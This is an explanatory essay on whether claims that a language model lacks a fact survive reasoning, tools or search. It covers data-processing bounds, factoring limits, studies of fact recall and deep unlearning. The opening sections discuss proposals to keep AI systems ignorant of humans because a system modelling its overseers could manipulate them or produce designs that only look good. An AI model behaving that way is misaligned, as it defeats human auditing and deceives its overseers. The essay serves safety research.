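# Knowledge that a model can reconstruct at inference time through reasoning, tools or search

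## What it means to say that a model lacks a fact

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text and then writes text in reply to a question. It draws some of its answers from that training and works out or looks up the rest while it answers, a stage called inference. The difference matters for some AI safety proposals that rely on a model's ignorance. In these proposals, a developer builds a system that is good at a subject such as mathematics and keeps out of its training whatever would teach it about human beings or about itself. Such a system is a *domain-restricted model*. An *absence claim* is a statement that a given model does not know, or cannot produce, some fact or kind of fact.

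### Why anyone would want a model that knows little about people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant called for more work on AI designs without human models. They use "human model" to mean any representation a system learns of what people want, what they approve of, or how they think.

Much of Kumar and Garrabrant's case rests on how people check a machine's work. Suppose a very capable system designs a transit network for a new city, and its owners inspect the design before construction. If the system has information about transport but none about its owners, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it also has an accurate model of what they approve of, it may have fitted the design to their approval. The owners should then expect a design that merely looks good wherever such a design is easier to find than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this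 using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The more information a system's outputs share with human judgement, the less independent an audit by human judgement becomes.

They also worry about bugs. A system that pursues the wrong goal because of a programming error (their toy example is a flipped plus or minus sign) could do worse things if that goal is tied to a detailed picture of human preferences than if it concerns abstract puzzles. A system with a good psychological model of its overseers can also manipulate them more easily, since it can predict which mistakes they will make. They add that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

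They concede that it is not obvious how to use a system well if it has no idea of human wants, except on tasks that somebody can specify completely, and that explicit specifications tend to leave out things people care about. They also concede that modelling people may be the best way to perform well on many tasks, and that some information about people gets in anyway. For example, a transit network is for people to ride on, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer.

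In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (2021), a conversation posted by Rob Bensinger, DeepMind alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised a different objection. He argued that a ban on human models would prevent overseers from judging how a system reaches its results as well as the results themselves, and that this kind of oversight could make a capable system much safer. Garrabrant argued, and Shah came to agree, that feedback on a system's reasoning teaches it a lot about the people who give the feedback, because it has to learn what satisfies them. Shah would still rather work on this oversight than ban human models. Garrabrant, however, has little hope that overseers will learn to tell legitimate thinking about people from manipulative thinking about them. It seems just about possible to him that they could learn to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, perhaps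 with twenty years of work.

Shah mostly accepted that a science system somewhat smarter than people would have trouble deceiving them if it knew nothing about them. A vastly more capable system scared him more. If it has goals, it may seek resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world and the people in it, and it could learn fast. If he is right, what a system can learn after training matters more than what it lacks when training ends, so a claim that it lacks a fact at that point provides little reassurance.

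### How a model produces an answer

A model's *weights* are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. In most systems they stay fixed once training ends. The model reads and writes *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Its *context* is everything available to it at a given moment, including the question, any instructions or documents, and whatever it has written so far. The model uses its weights and context to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*, then adds it to the context and repeats the process. Because of sampling, the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next.

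Researchers often report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, a hundred attempts include a correct one with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Whether the model knows the answer is debatable, since somebody still has to identify the correct attempt among the hundred.

Many models write a *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought or a scratchpad, before they answer. The model does a limited amount of computation per token, so a longer trace lets it do more on the same question. The trace also keeps intermediate results in the context. A model can use *tools* by writing a request in an agreed format. The surrounding software then runs code, opens a file or queries a search engine, and pastes the result into the context, where the model reads it like any other text.

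The *toolset* is what a model may use besides its weights and the question. The *inference budget* is how much computation it may use while answering, measured in tokens, attempts, time or money. A model answers *closed-book* when it has no outside source of information.

### Stored, implied and obtainable facts

A model trained only on mathematical text almost certainly encodes in its weights the fact that there is no largest prime number, because the proof appears in many textbooks. A fact encoded in the weights is a *stored fact*, even if the model gets it wrong under some wordings of the question.

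Quite possibly, no training document states the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰⁰ is divided by 13. But the model has learned Fermat's little theorem, which implies that 7¹² leaves remainder 1. Since 1000 = 83 × 12 + 4, 7¹⁰⁰⁰ leaves the same remainder as 7⁴, or 2401, and that remainder is 9. This answer is an *implied fact*, meaning that the weights do not encode it but it follows from things they do encode. Implied facts need not be certain. A very large odd number that passes many rounds of a randomised primality test is almost surely prime, and a model that has run the test has good grounds for saying so without a proof.

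A final example is the customer number of a particular client at a bank that draws nine digits at random for each client. The model cannot calculate this number. It can get the number only if someone puts it into the context or a tool fetches it from the bank's files, and in that case it is an *obtainable fact*. If the bank has destroyed its files, nobody can obtain the number.

The boundaries are easier to define than to test. A correct 9 may come from memory, from calculation or, about one time in thirteen, from a blind guess. An evaluator who sees only the answer cannot tell which.

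Developers usually make a model ignorant in one of two ways, both of which act on stored facts. *Data filtering* removes documents on a subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it no longer produces selected knowledge. A filter that dropped every page mentioning 7¹⁰⁰⁰ would not remove Fermat's theorem, so the model could still work out the 9.

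### Implicit and algorithmic knowledge

Logicians have faced this problem too. In the standard formal account, which goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka in 1962, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. Such an agent knows all the logical consequences of whatever it knows, which no actual reasoner comes close to doing. Hintikka named this defect logical omniscience.

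One repair is to keep the old notion of knowledge and add a second. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) builds on a framework that Halpern, Moses and Vardi introduced in 1994. *Implicit knowledge*, written K, is everything that follows from the agent's information. *Algorithmic knowledge*, written X, depends on a procedure that the agent runs. The procedure takes a statement and the agent's information and returns "Yes" if it determines that the agent knows the statement, "No" if it determines that the agent does not, and "?" if it cannot determine either. The agent has algorithmic knowledge of a statement exactly when the procedure returns "Yes". If K holds of a statement *p* and of "if *p* then *q*", it must also hold of *q*, but an agent can have algorithmic knowledge of the first two without having it of *q*.

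For a language model, implicit knowledge (K) is everything that follows from the weights and the context, while algorithmic knowledge (X) is what the model returns when it runs with a particular budget and set of tools. Tests measure only algorithmic knowledge, so a failed test is evidence against X but leaves K open. When a developer reports that a model "does not know" a fact after a round of failed questions, the claim applies only to the budget and tools used in the test. The logic also treats the answers "No" and "?" alike, as a lack of algorithmic knowledge. Similarly, a benchmark gives the same zero to a model that has tried every route and a model that stopped after fifty tokens.

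Sampling fits the framework, because Halpern and Pucella allow procedures that toss coins. They treat the sequence of tosses as one more input, so the procedure returns "Yes" with some probability. They also drop the requirement that the procedure be *sound*, meaning that its definite answers are always correct. A "Yes" from an unsound procedure is then evidence, and how far to trust it depends on how likely the statement was beforehand. If a procedure returns "Yes" for every true statement and for 1% of false ones, then out of a thousand candidate statements of which one is true, about eleven will get a "Yes", ten of them wrongly. A model that produces a missing fact along with ten confident errors is therefore of little use to its user.

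In *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, Pucella studies agents whose procedure is a fixed set of inference rules. Such an agent applies the rules to its observations, and everything it can derive this way is the *deductive closure* of those observations. His main example is an eavesdropper who has intercepted an encrypted message, an encrypted copy of the key that opens the message, and a plain copy of the key that opens that copy. The eavesdropper can use the plain key to decrypt the encrypted one, then use that key to decrypt the message, but needs all three items to do so. Withholding any one of them would keep the message secret, whereas withholding the message's plain text would make no difference because the eavesdropper never had it.

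Closure under rules like these only ever grows. If a fact follows from a set of premises, it still follows after someone adds more premises, so each document that a user pastes into the context can enlarge what the model is in a position to derive and can never shrink it. (A real model may get distracted by the extra text. That is a failure of the procedure, and the implication survives it.)

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, suggests that knowing often amounts to having an internal method for answering a whole family of questions in a reasonable amount of time. He points out that someone can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a forced win, although the rules determine the answer. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, for instance by noticing that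 it equals 40² − 3², but the same people would probably need a while to find the prime factors of 1591. Both questions concern the same fact, so it is hard to say whether these people know it.

Aaronson avoids the paradox by not asking about single facts. Someone can, without contradiction, have a fast method for multiplying but none for factoring. The example matters in practice for claims that a model lacks a fact, because the result of a test depends on the direction in which the evaluator asks the question. A model that cannot name a fact may well confirm it when the question supplies it.

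### The limit of information

One kind of absence claim rests on a theorem. Let F be the missing fact, treated as a random quantity because someone who lacks it can only assign probabilities to its possible values. Let W be the model's weights and C its context. A closed-book answer depends on W, on C and on the random draws of sampling, which have nothing to do with F. The *data-processing inequality* then gives

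I(F; output) ≤ I(F; W, C)

where I is mutual information, in bits. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state the general result: no processing of collected data, whether deterministic or random, can increase the information that the data carry about their source. A reasoning trace is processing in this sense. However long it runs, it cannot add information about F that was missing from the weights and the context.

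The bank's customer number has nine random digits, so there are a billion possibilities, or about 30 bits (log₂ of a billion). If the model was never given the number or anything that depends on it, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero. Even after a million tokens of reasoning, each guess has a one-in-a-billion chance of being correct. If a document revealed the first three digits, a million possibilities remain, or about 20 bits, and reasoning cannot reduce those either.

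A model that lacks a number cannot identify it by repeated guessing alone. A billion different guesses are sure to include the right number, so pass@k at k equal to a billion would be perfect, but the model cannot tell which guess is right unless something outside confirms it, such as a login page that accepts one number and rejects the others. Each rejection gives the model a little outside information, so the answer is no longer closed-book.

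When a model uses tools, the bound becomes I(F; W, C, R), where R is what the tools return. A code interpreter with no access to a network or to anyone's files can only compute on what the model gives it, so it doesn't change the bound. A search engine can supply all 30 bits in one reply.

This argument is about as firm a basis as there is for claiming that a model lacks a fact, but it applies to fewer facts than it seems to. It requires knowing what the weights reveal about F, which is easiest when F is a random number, because nothing else depends on it. Most facts about people are connected to many other facts, and text on other subjects may contain evidence for them. For mathematics, the inequality gives no basis for claiming absence. A theorem has no randomness in it, and Finzi and colleagues observe that in Shannon's theory, anything that is not random carries no information. There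 is therefore no information to withhold from the model, and the only obstacle is the work of deriving the theorem.

### The limit of computation

Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, to show how much computation it can take to get from rules to the knowledge they imply. AlphaZero trained on no human games. It started from the rules and played against itself for thousands of hours on specialised chips, ending up with superhuman skill and megabytes of chess knowledge in its weights. By classical measures of information, the rules already contained all of that knowledge. For anyone with limited computing power, though, having the rules is very different from having the trained system, and Finzi and colleagues argue that a measure of information should reflect this difference.

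Finzi and colleagues also measured the effect in small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They trained the networks on eight steps of rule 30, a cellular automaton. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. The networks predicted the final row from the starting row as well as information theory permits. When they had to predict the final row first and then recover the starting row from it, they fell short of the theoretical optimum. Mathematicians believe rule 30 is hard to run backwards but have not proved it, so the gap could in principle reflect a weakness of these networks.

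The cleanest example is the product of two large primes. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one factorisation into primes, so the product determines its two factors. By the data-processing inequality, a model that has the product in its context is therefore missing no information about the factors, but it still has to compute them. Aaronson notes that multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n*² steps, whereas factoring an *n*-digit number with the number field sieve, the fastest known method, takes very roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of *n*. RSA encryption depends on this gap, since it makes such a product public and keeps the primes secret. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, by Halpern and Pucella, therefore uses an attacker who cannot factor a large number as a standard example of an agent that is not logically omniscient.

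Records from an old public challenge are a better guide than growth rates to how much computation it takes to factor a particular number. In 2020 a French and American team factored RSA-250, a product of 250 digits, using 2,700 years of processor-core time spread over tens of thousands of machines, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu of Cognition had the factors of RSA-260, which is ten digits longer. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that this took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, worth some $414,000, and that the main computation ran for about two weeks. Lu also used the number field sieve, and the savings came from faster hardware and better code, part of which AI coding agents helped to write.

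So RSA-260 always implied its factors, but nobody could state them until somebody paid for the calculation. The keys that protect ordinary internet traffic are much harder to factor because they have at least 2,048 binary digits, compared with 862 for RSA-260. Cook's *New RSA number factored* estimates that factoring an 862-bit key takes about 2⁷⁴ operations, and Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives 2¹¹² for a 2,048-bit key. If the two estimates are on the same scale, the larger key takes 2³⁸ (about 270 billion) times as much computation, which would cost around a hundred quadrillion dollars at Lu's prices. A model that has such a key in its context but not the factors therefore lacks them in every sense that matters to the key's owner.

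This limit is less firm than the limit of information, because nobody has proved that factoring must be slow. Aaronson calls the gap between multiplying and factoring a conjecture. In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI laboratory had broken 2,048-bit RSA, and Germany's federal cybersecurity agency began to examine them. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026) reported that no laboratory had publicly claimed the break by 30 November. People outside the laboratories could say only that no publicly known method could feasibly factor such a key. With a better algorithm, a model could find the factors without any change to its weights.

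## Recovering stored facts by reasoning for longer

Models often get a stored fact wrong when they answer directly and get it right after writing a reasoning trace, even though a stored fact, unlike the factors of a large number, doesn't have to be calculated. An evaluator who asks only for short closed-book answers will record such a fact as missing.

This happens because training adjusts the weights so that the model continues particular passages correctly, and a user's question may look quite different from those passages. The same weights can make the right name very likely after one phrase and very unlikely after another. The best-known case is the *reversal curse*, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often cannot answer "A" when asked what B is. For example, a model may have learned that the rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and still fail to name Oasis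 when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

### How many errors are failures of recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate facts that a model lacks from facts that it stores but cannot recall. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they wrote tests of storage and tests of knowledge. One fact is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test storage, they showed the model the article up to the word "bassist" and either let it continue the text or asked it a question. To test knowledge, they asked four questions without the passage, two about the bassist's name and two about the band's.

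The model answers every question eight times. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored if more than half the gradable answers are right on either storage test. They count it as known only if the model passes all four bare questions. They switch reasoning off for the storage tests so the model has little chance to work out an answer it never stored.

The strongest of the 13 models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning, these models failed to recall 26–34%. So even on the least favourable figures, about four in five of the facts that an evaluator would have marked as missing were in the weights. With reasoning, the models still failed to recall 11–12%.

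Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact needs one success to count as stored and four to count as known. A model that names the bassist but not the band can reach the fact, but it is still counted as a failure. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which almost every developer trains on, so the 95–98% is weak evidence about obscure material. Still, the definitions alone probably don't explain a gap this large. Failures of recall made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors even with reasoning switched on.

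Rare facts show the difference between storage and recall most clearly. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Larger models don't necessarily recall better. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% to 23% as the models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion weights, while failures of recall made up a growing share of the errors.

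Reversed questions were harder than direct ones for 12 of the 13 models when the model had to produce the answer, but they were no harder in multiple choice, where they were easier for nine models. A model that can pick Love and Money out of four bands evidently has some link from the bassist to the band, even if it can't produce the band's name without seeing the options.

### Right answers that a model never produces

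Sampling many answers should help find a fact that a model reaches only sometimes, but it often produces no correct answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions to three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights and drew 1,000 answers to each. The questions were about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, where lucky guesses are unlikely. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong.

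They then looked inside the models. As a model processes a question together with a candidate answer, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a hidden state and estimates whether the candidate is right. They trained it on other questions so that it could not learn the test answers. Their measure of knowledge for a question is

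K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

K can be computed from the probe's scores or from the probabilities the model gives, such as the probability of generating the answer or of calling it true. If the probe gives a higher K than any score based on the model's output, the weights hold knowledge that the output doesn't show. The probe gave a higher K in all 12 combinations of model and question type, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

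One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" a probability of 0.012. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, "Volvo" second, and every BMW answer below them.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. This fell to 7.2% under a stricter definition, which also required that no other wording of the right answer had appeared and that the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. These percentages are sensitive to grading errors, because one mislabelled candidate can make a perfect ranking imperfect or the reverse. The probe can also rank the right answer only if somebody supplies it, so it can show that the weights contain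 information about a fact but can't retrieve that fact for a user who doesn't know it.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion by training models. They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely, and rewarded correct answers given without a reasoning trace. They removed every test question that asked about a fact in the training set. Accuracy on three of their four benchmarks still rose by about 27% on average relative to the starting level. After training, models correctly answered 6–13% of the test questions they had missed in all 128 samples before training. A few of these may be lucky guesses, but training had not supplied the answers.

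Even 128 misses in a row don't rule out a success rate as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, assuming the attempts are independent. Yang and colleagues also found that, with 256 samples, the untrained models could produce most of the answers the trained ones had gained, so training had mainly made rare answers common. Training had almost no effect on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard factual questions on which the models scored around 4–5% beforehand.

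### Switching reasoning on

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked whether reasoning lets models recall stored facts that they miss when answering directly, even over repeated attempts. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, hybrid models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection from SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, whose questions follow fixed templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?". The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question in each mode.

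Pass@k was higher with reasoning for every model on both sets. It nearly doubled in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. The advantage often grew with the number of samples. If reasoning only made already likely correct answers more likely, sampling more direct answers should have closed the gap.

To compare models, Gekhman and colleagues combined the results into a single number:

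Ω = Σ k·gₖ / Σ k, with k running from 1 to 100

Here gₖ is the relative gain in pass@k from reasoning, and the gain at 100 samples counts a hundred times as much as the gain at one. Weaker models had a higher Ω, which the researchers read as a sign that those models recall their stored facts less well without reasoning. But the measure itself contributes to this pattern, because going from 10% to 20% counts as a gain of 100%, while going from 50% to 60% counts as only 20%.

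Reasoning can also help by splitting a hard question into easy ones. To name the author of a book that won a certain prize in a certain year, a model can first recall the book and then its author. The researchers doubt that this explains much here. Each EntityQuestions template covers a single link between two things, and 903 of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA-Verified are not labelled as needing several steps or reasoning. Reasoning helped no more on the questions with those labels than on the others, but there were too few of them for a precise comparison, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the data did not rule out a gain of zero on them.

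Alternatively, reasoning may raise pass@k only by making the guesses more varied, and so more likely to include the right one. To test this, Calderon and colleagues counted how often a model was right in most of its eight attempts, which more varied guessing cannot improve. Models trained to reason were right more consistently with reasoning on. With reasoning, most of the Gemma 3 models, which write a chain of thought only when prompted to, gave at least one right answer to more questions but were consistently right on fewer. Varied guessing may therefore explain much of the gain in those models but little of it in models trained to reason.

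### Extra computation from meaningless text

In one experiment in *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each reasoning trace from Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer again. With this filler, single-attempt accuracy rose from 0.206 without reasoning to 0.262 on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions.

Filler can help because a longer trace gives the model more computation before it answers, regardless of the tokens' content. The researchers call this a *computational buffer*.

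The researchers also ran the model in reasoning mode with "Let me think." written only once, to test whether it had answered better just because reasoning mode was on, for example because it had seen more training examples in that mode. The model did worse than with the full-length filler, which differed only in length.

One question was about the year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington. The model answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning, although its trace contained only a restatement of the question and a plan for a web search it could not run. It also answered 2018 after long filler, but gave a wrong answer after a single "Let me think." A one-year difference in one example could be luck, so the case for a buffer depends on the averages.

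On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No length of filler matched real reasoning across the pass@k curve, but filler came close on single attempts. With its own reasoning traces, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on single attempts at slightly reduced versions of the two question sets.

Early studies found no benefit from filler, and later ones trained models specifically to use it. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that models now learn to do this as a by-product of learning to reason. For an evaluator, this means a trace with nothing relevant in it may still have helped the model recall the answer.

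### Related facts as a route to the answer

Real reasoning traces on these questions mostly list candidates, plan searches and mention related facts. They rarely contain a chain of logic. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts account for much of the improvement in recall, just as thinking about a holiday can bring back the name of a hotel. They call this *factual priming*.

To test this, the researchers used a second model to extract the facts from each trace. They deleted any fact that repeated the question and any statement that linked the question to the right answer or to the model's final answer. They gave the remaining list to Gemini 2.5 Flash as context, with reasoning switched off. In another version, they put the list in place of the trace. As a control, they replaced the list with meaningless text of similar length.

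The facts beat the meaningless text by a wide margin in both versions. With reasoning off, a short list of facts recovered most of the pass@k gain from full reasoning. When the list replaced the reasoning trace, it matched full reasoning on EntityQuestions at a small fraction of the length. Some lists still mentioned the right answer in another context, which might have revealed it to the model, so the researchers repeated the reasoning-off test with every mention of the answer removed. The facts still did much better than the control.

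Their worked example is a question about who was the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model incorrectly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly arrived at Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then deleted the tenth king from the list and gave the model the other nine entries with reasoning off, and it still named Birendra. When given meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

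Most likely, the nine names recreate something close to the passages in which the model learned the tenth, much as the Wikipedia passage does in the storage test of Calderon and colleagues. The model is not deducing a fact it never stored, because the nine names do not imply the tenth. The experiment with reasoning off also shows that the related facts do not have to come from the model, so a user who pastes in the first nine kings can get a correct answer from a model that fails when given the question alone.

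### Invented facts

A model that recalls related facts while reasoning can also invent some. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check each fact in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces. They excluded traces that stated no facts or whose facts the checker could not confirm or refute. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the traces with only true facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one invented fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

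Much of this difference probably comes from question difficulty, since hard questions produce both more invented facts and more wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared traces on the same question, using only questions with at least ten traces of each kind. They plotted accuracy with an invented fact against accuracy without one and fitted a line, whose slope would be 1 if invented facts made no difference. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, so the effect remained but looked much smaller than the raw percentages suggest. The researchers did not plant false facts in otherwise identical traces, which would test more directly whether the inventions cause the errors.

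The researchers also simulated choosing only traces whose facts had all passed the check. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Because the check used web search, those gains are not available to a closed-book model.

Reasoning for longer does not always help a model recover stored facts, and can make its answers worse. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on closed-book questions with increasing amounts of reasoning. For most of the models, accuracy did not rise consistently. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro improved by over six points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but gained nothing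 more at 2,048.

Longer reasoning often led to more wrong answers. Most of the models were told to answer only if they were sure, but several attempted more questions when they reasoned for longer. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the share of SimpleQA questions it got wrong rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at the lowest reasoning setting. In one trace, the model first suggests that a researcher received an honour "maybe in 2005", then adds made-up supporting details, and finally expresses fair confidence in the wrong year.

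These results fit with *Thinking to Recall* better than the title suggests. Zhao and colleagues note that some reasoning can still be better than none, and that it is the return on further reasoning that flattens out. They also turn the information limit into a limit on accuracy. If a question has m equally likely answers and the trained model carries I bits of information about the right one, then

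accuracy ≤ (I + 1) / log₂ m

Suppose a model saw a random half of a bank's nine-digit customer numbers in training. Averaged over all customers, it has about 15 of the 30 bits needed to specify a number, so its accuracy cannot exceed about 54%, however long it reasons. Reasoning can only help it recall the numbers it saw.

### Training a model to search its own memory

Developers mostly use mathematics and code to train models to reason, since answers there are easy to check. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) suspected that such models are not especially good at using reasoning to recall facts. They give the example of naming Australia's capital, where it may help to go through the country's major cities and consider the idea of a purpose-built capital before settling on Canberra.

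Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four reasoning models improved recall on two sets of factual questions by 0.8 points on average. Three of the four models got slightly worse at mathematics, which suggests that they already reasoned well on those problems without the added instruction. Forcing the models to leave their reasoning empty lowered recall by 6.9% on average.

Ma and Hewitt then trained gpt-oss-20b by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, rewarding only the final answer. Its score on held-out TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Its scores on two other question sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, rose by 4.2 and 2.1 points. Its SimpleQA score rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, too small a change to rule out chance.

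The reasoning traces did not look much better after training. Their average length rose from 94 to 107 tokens, and when the trained model succeeded where the original had failed, it often just named the right answer earlier. Ma and Hewitt point out that the best reasoning for recall is whatever retrieves the fact, even if it makes no sense to a reader. A claim that a model lacks a fact, when based on a reasoning test, therefore also depends on how well the model has learned to use its reasoning for recall, which a modest amount of further training can change.

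### Testing for access and testing for storage

A closed-book test without reasoning measures access, so a failure shows only that the model did not produce the fact when it had to answer one form of question at once. The test detects more stored facts when the model is allowed to reason. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known. Some stored facts still go undetected, and how the success rate changes with much larger token budgets is a separate question.

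An evaluator can test whether a model has stored a fact by giving it the text from which it probably learned the fact, or by training a probe on its hidden states. Both methods require the evaluator to know the right answer already, and a probe also requires access to the model's internals. Both are better at showing that a fact is present than that it is absent, because a different passage or a better probe might succeed where the first failed.

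Whether reasoning can recover a fact also depends on whether the developer filtered it out of the training data or unlearned it afterwards. If filtering really kept the fact out of the weights, there is no memory for filler or related facts to bring back. Reasoning recovered only 5–20% of the facts that had failed the storage tests, and some of those may have been stored after all. Reasoning is more likely to recover an unlearned fact, because unlearning may leave the fact in the weights and only make it harder to reach. All of these experiments used general-purpose models, so they do not show how much reasoning would recover after unlearning. The example of the tenth king of Nepal suggests testing this by asking for the unlearned fact after supplying the facts that usually appear beside it.

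## Deducing a missing fact from facts the model still has

Even when a developer has removed a fact and no wording of the question retrieves it, the model may retain other facts that imply it. Suppose a developer deletes the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, it can deduce the deleted fact. This example comes from *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* by Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), which introduces a test for this problem.

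### Deductive closure in a small family

Wu and colleagues write a fact as a triple, so (Camila, child, Wyatt) means that Camila's child is Wyatt. A rule combines facts of a certain form into a new fact. One of their rules is

(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

With Camila as X, Wyatt as Y and Xavier as Z, the rule gives back the deleted fact.

Let S be the set of facts a model has and R a set of rules. The deductive closure, Cl(S, R), is the smallest set that contains S and to which the rules can add nothing. To compute it, apply every rule wherever it fits, add the conclusions to the set, and repeat until a round adds nothing new. If unlearning removes a set of facts U, the target fact *t* is out of reach of the rules only if

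t ∉ Cl(S \ U, R)

where S \ U means the facts that remain. Wu and colleagues call this *deep unlearning*. Unlearning is *superficial* if it removes the target but leaves facts that imply it.

To see what deep unlearning costs, give Wyatt a sister, Ana, and suppose the model knows six facts besides the target:

1. Wyatt's mother is Camila.
2. Wyatt's father is Xavier.
3. Camila's husband is Xavier.
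4. Xavier's wife is Camila.
5. Wyatt's sister is Ana.
6. Ana's mother is Camila.

Three more rules can be added to the husband rule: a mother's child is the person whose mother she is, a wife's husband is the man whose wife she is, and a girl's mother is also the mother of the girl's siblings. The target then follows from fact 1 alone, from facts 2 and 3, from facts 2 and 4, or from facts 5 and 6. Deep unlearning has to break all four routes, and there are four ways to do that without deleting more than necessary.

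| Deleted along with the target | What the model still knows |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5 | Camila and Xavier are married; Ana's mother is Camila |
| 1, 2, 6 | Camila and Xavier are married; Wyatt's sister is Ana |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | Wyatt's father is Xavier; Ana's mother is Camila |
| 1, 3, 4, 6 | Wyatt's father is Xavier; Wyatt's sister is Ana |

Removing one fact therefore means also removing at least three of the other six. The least harmful set to remove depends on what the model is for. The first option keeps the marriage but loses everything about Wyatt, while the last keeps Wyatt's father and sister but loses everything about Camila.

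In real families, the husband rule's conclusion is probable but not certain, because Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. A model can also use evidence that the rules don't cover. The name Wyatt Ross suggests that his father is a Ross, and a model can use that hint even if a deletion has blocked every deduction through the rules.

### A test with invented families

Wu and colleagues first considered using real facts but found the available databases too incomplete. Some entries, for example, list country B as a neighbour of country A but not the reverse. They therefore invented 100 people across four generations, with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs), and wrote 48 rules connecting the relationships. They trained four models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights until the models had memorised these facts. Then they chose 55 family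 facts and tried to remove them one at a time, using four unlearning methods.

For more than half of the facts in the dataset, their search found between 6 and 17 different minimal deletion sets, like the four in the table. They score a method against whichever minimal set M it came closest to removing:

recall = max over M of |U ∩ M| / |M|

They also measure accuracy, the share of facts outside that set that the model keeps. In the small family above, suppose a method deletes only the target and facts 1 and 5. These are three of the four facts in the first minimal set, so its recall is 0.75, and its accuracy is 1 because it deletes nothing outside the set. But facts 2 and 3 still imply that Wyatt is Camila's child.

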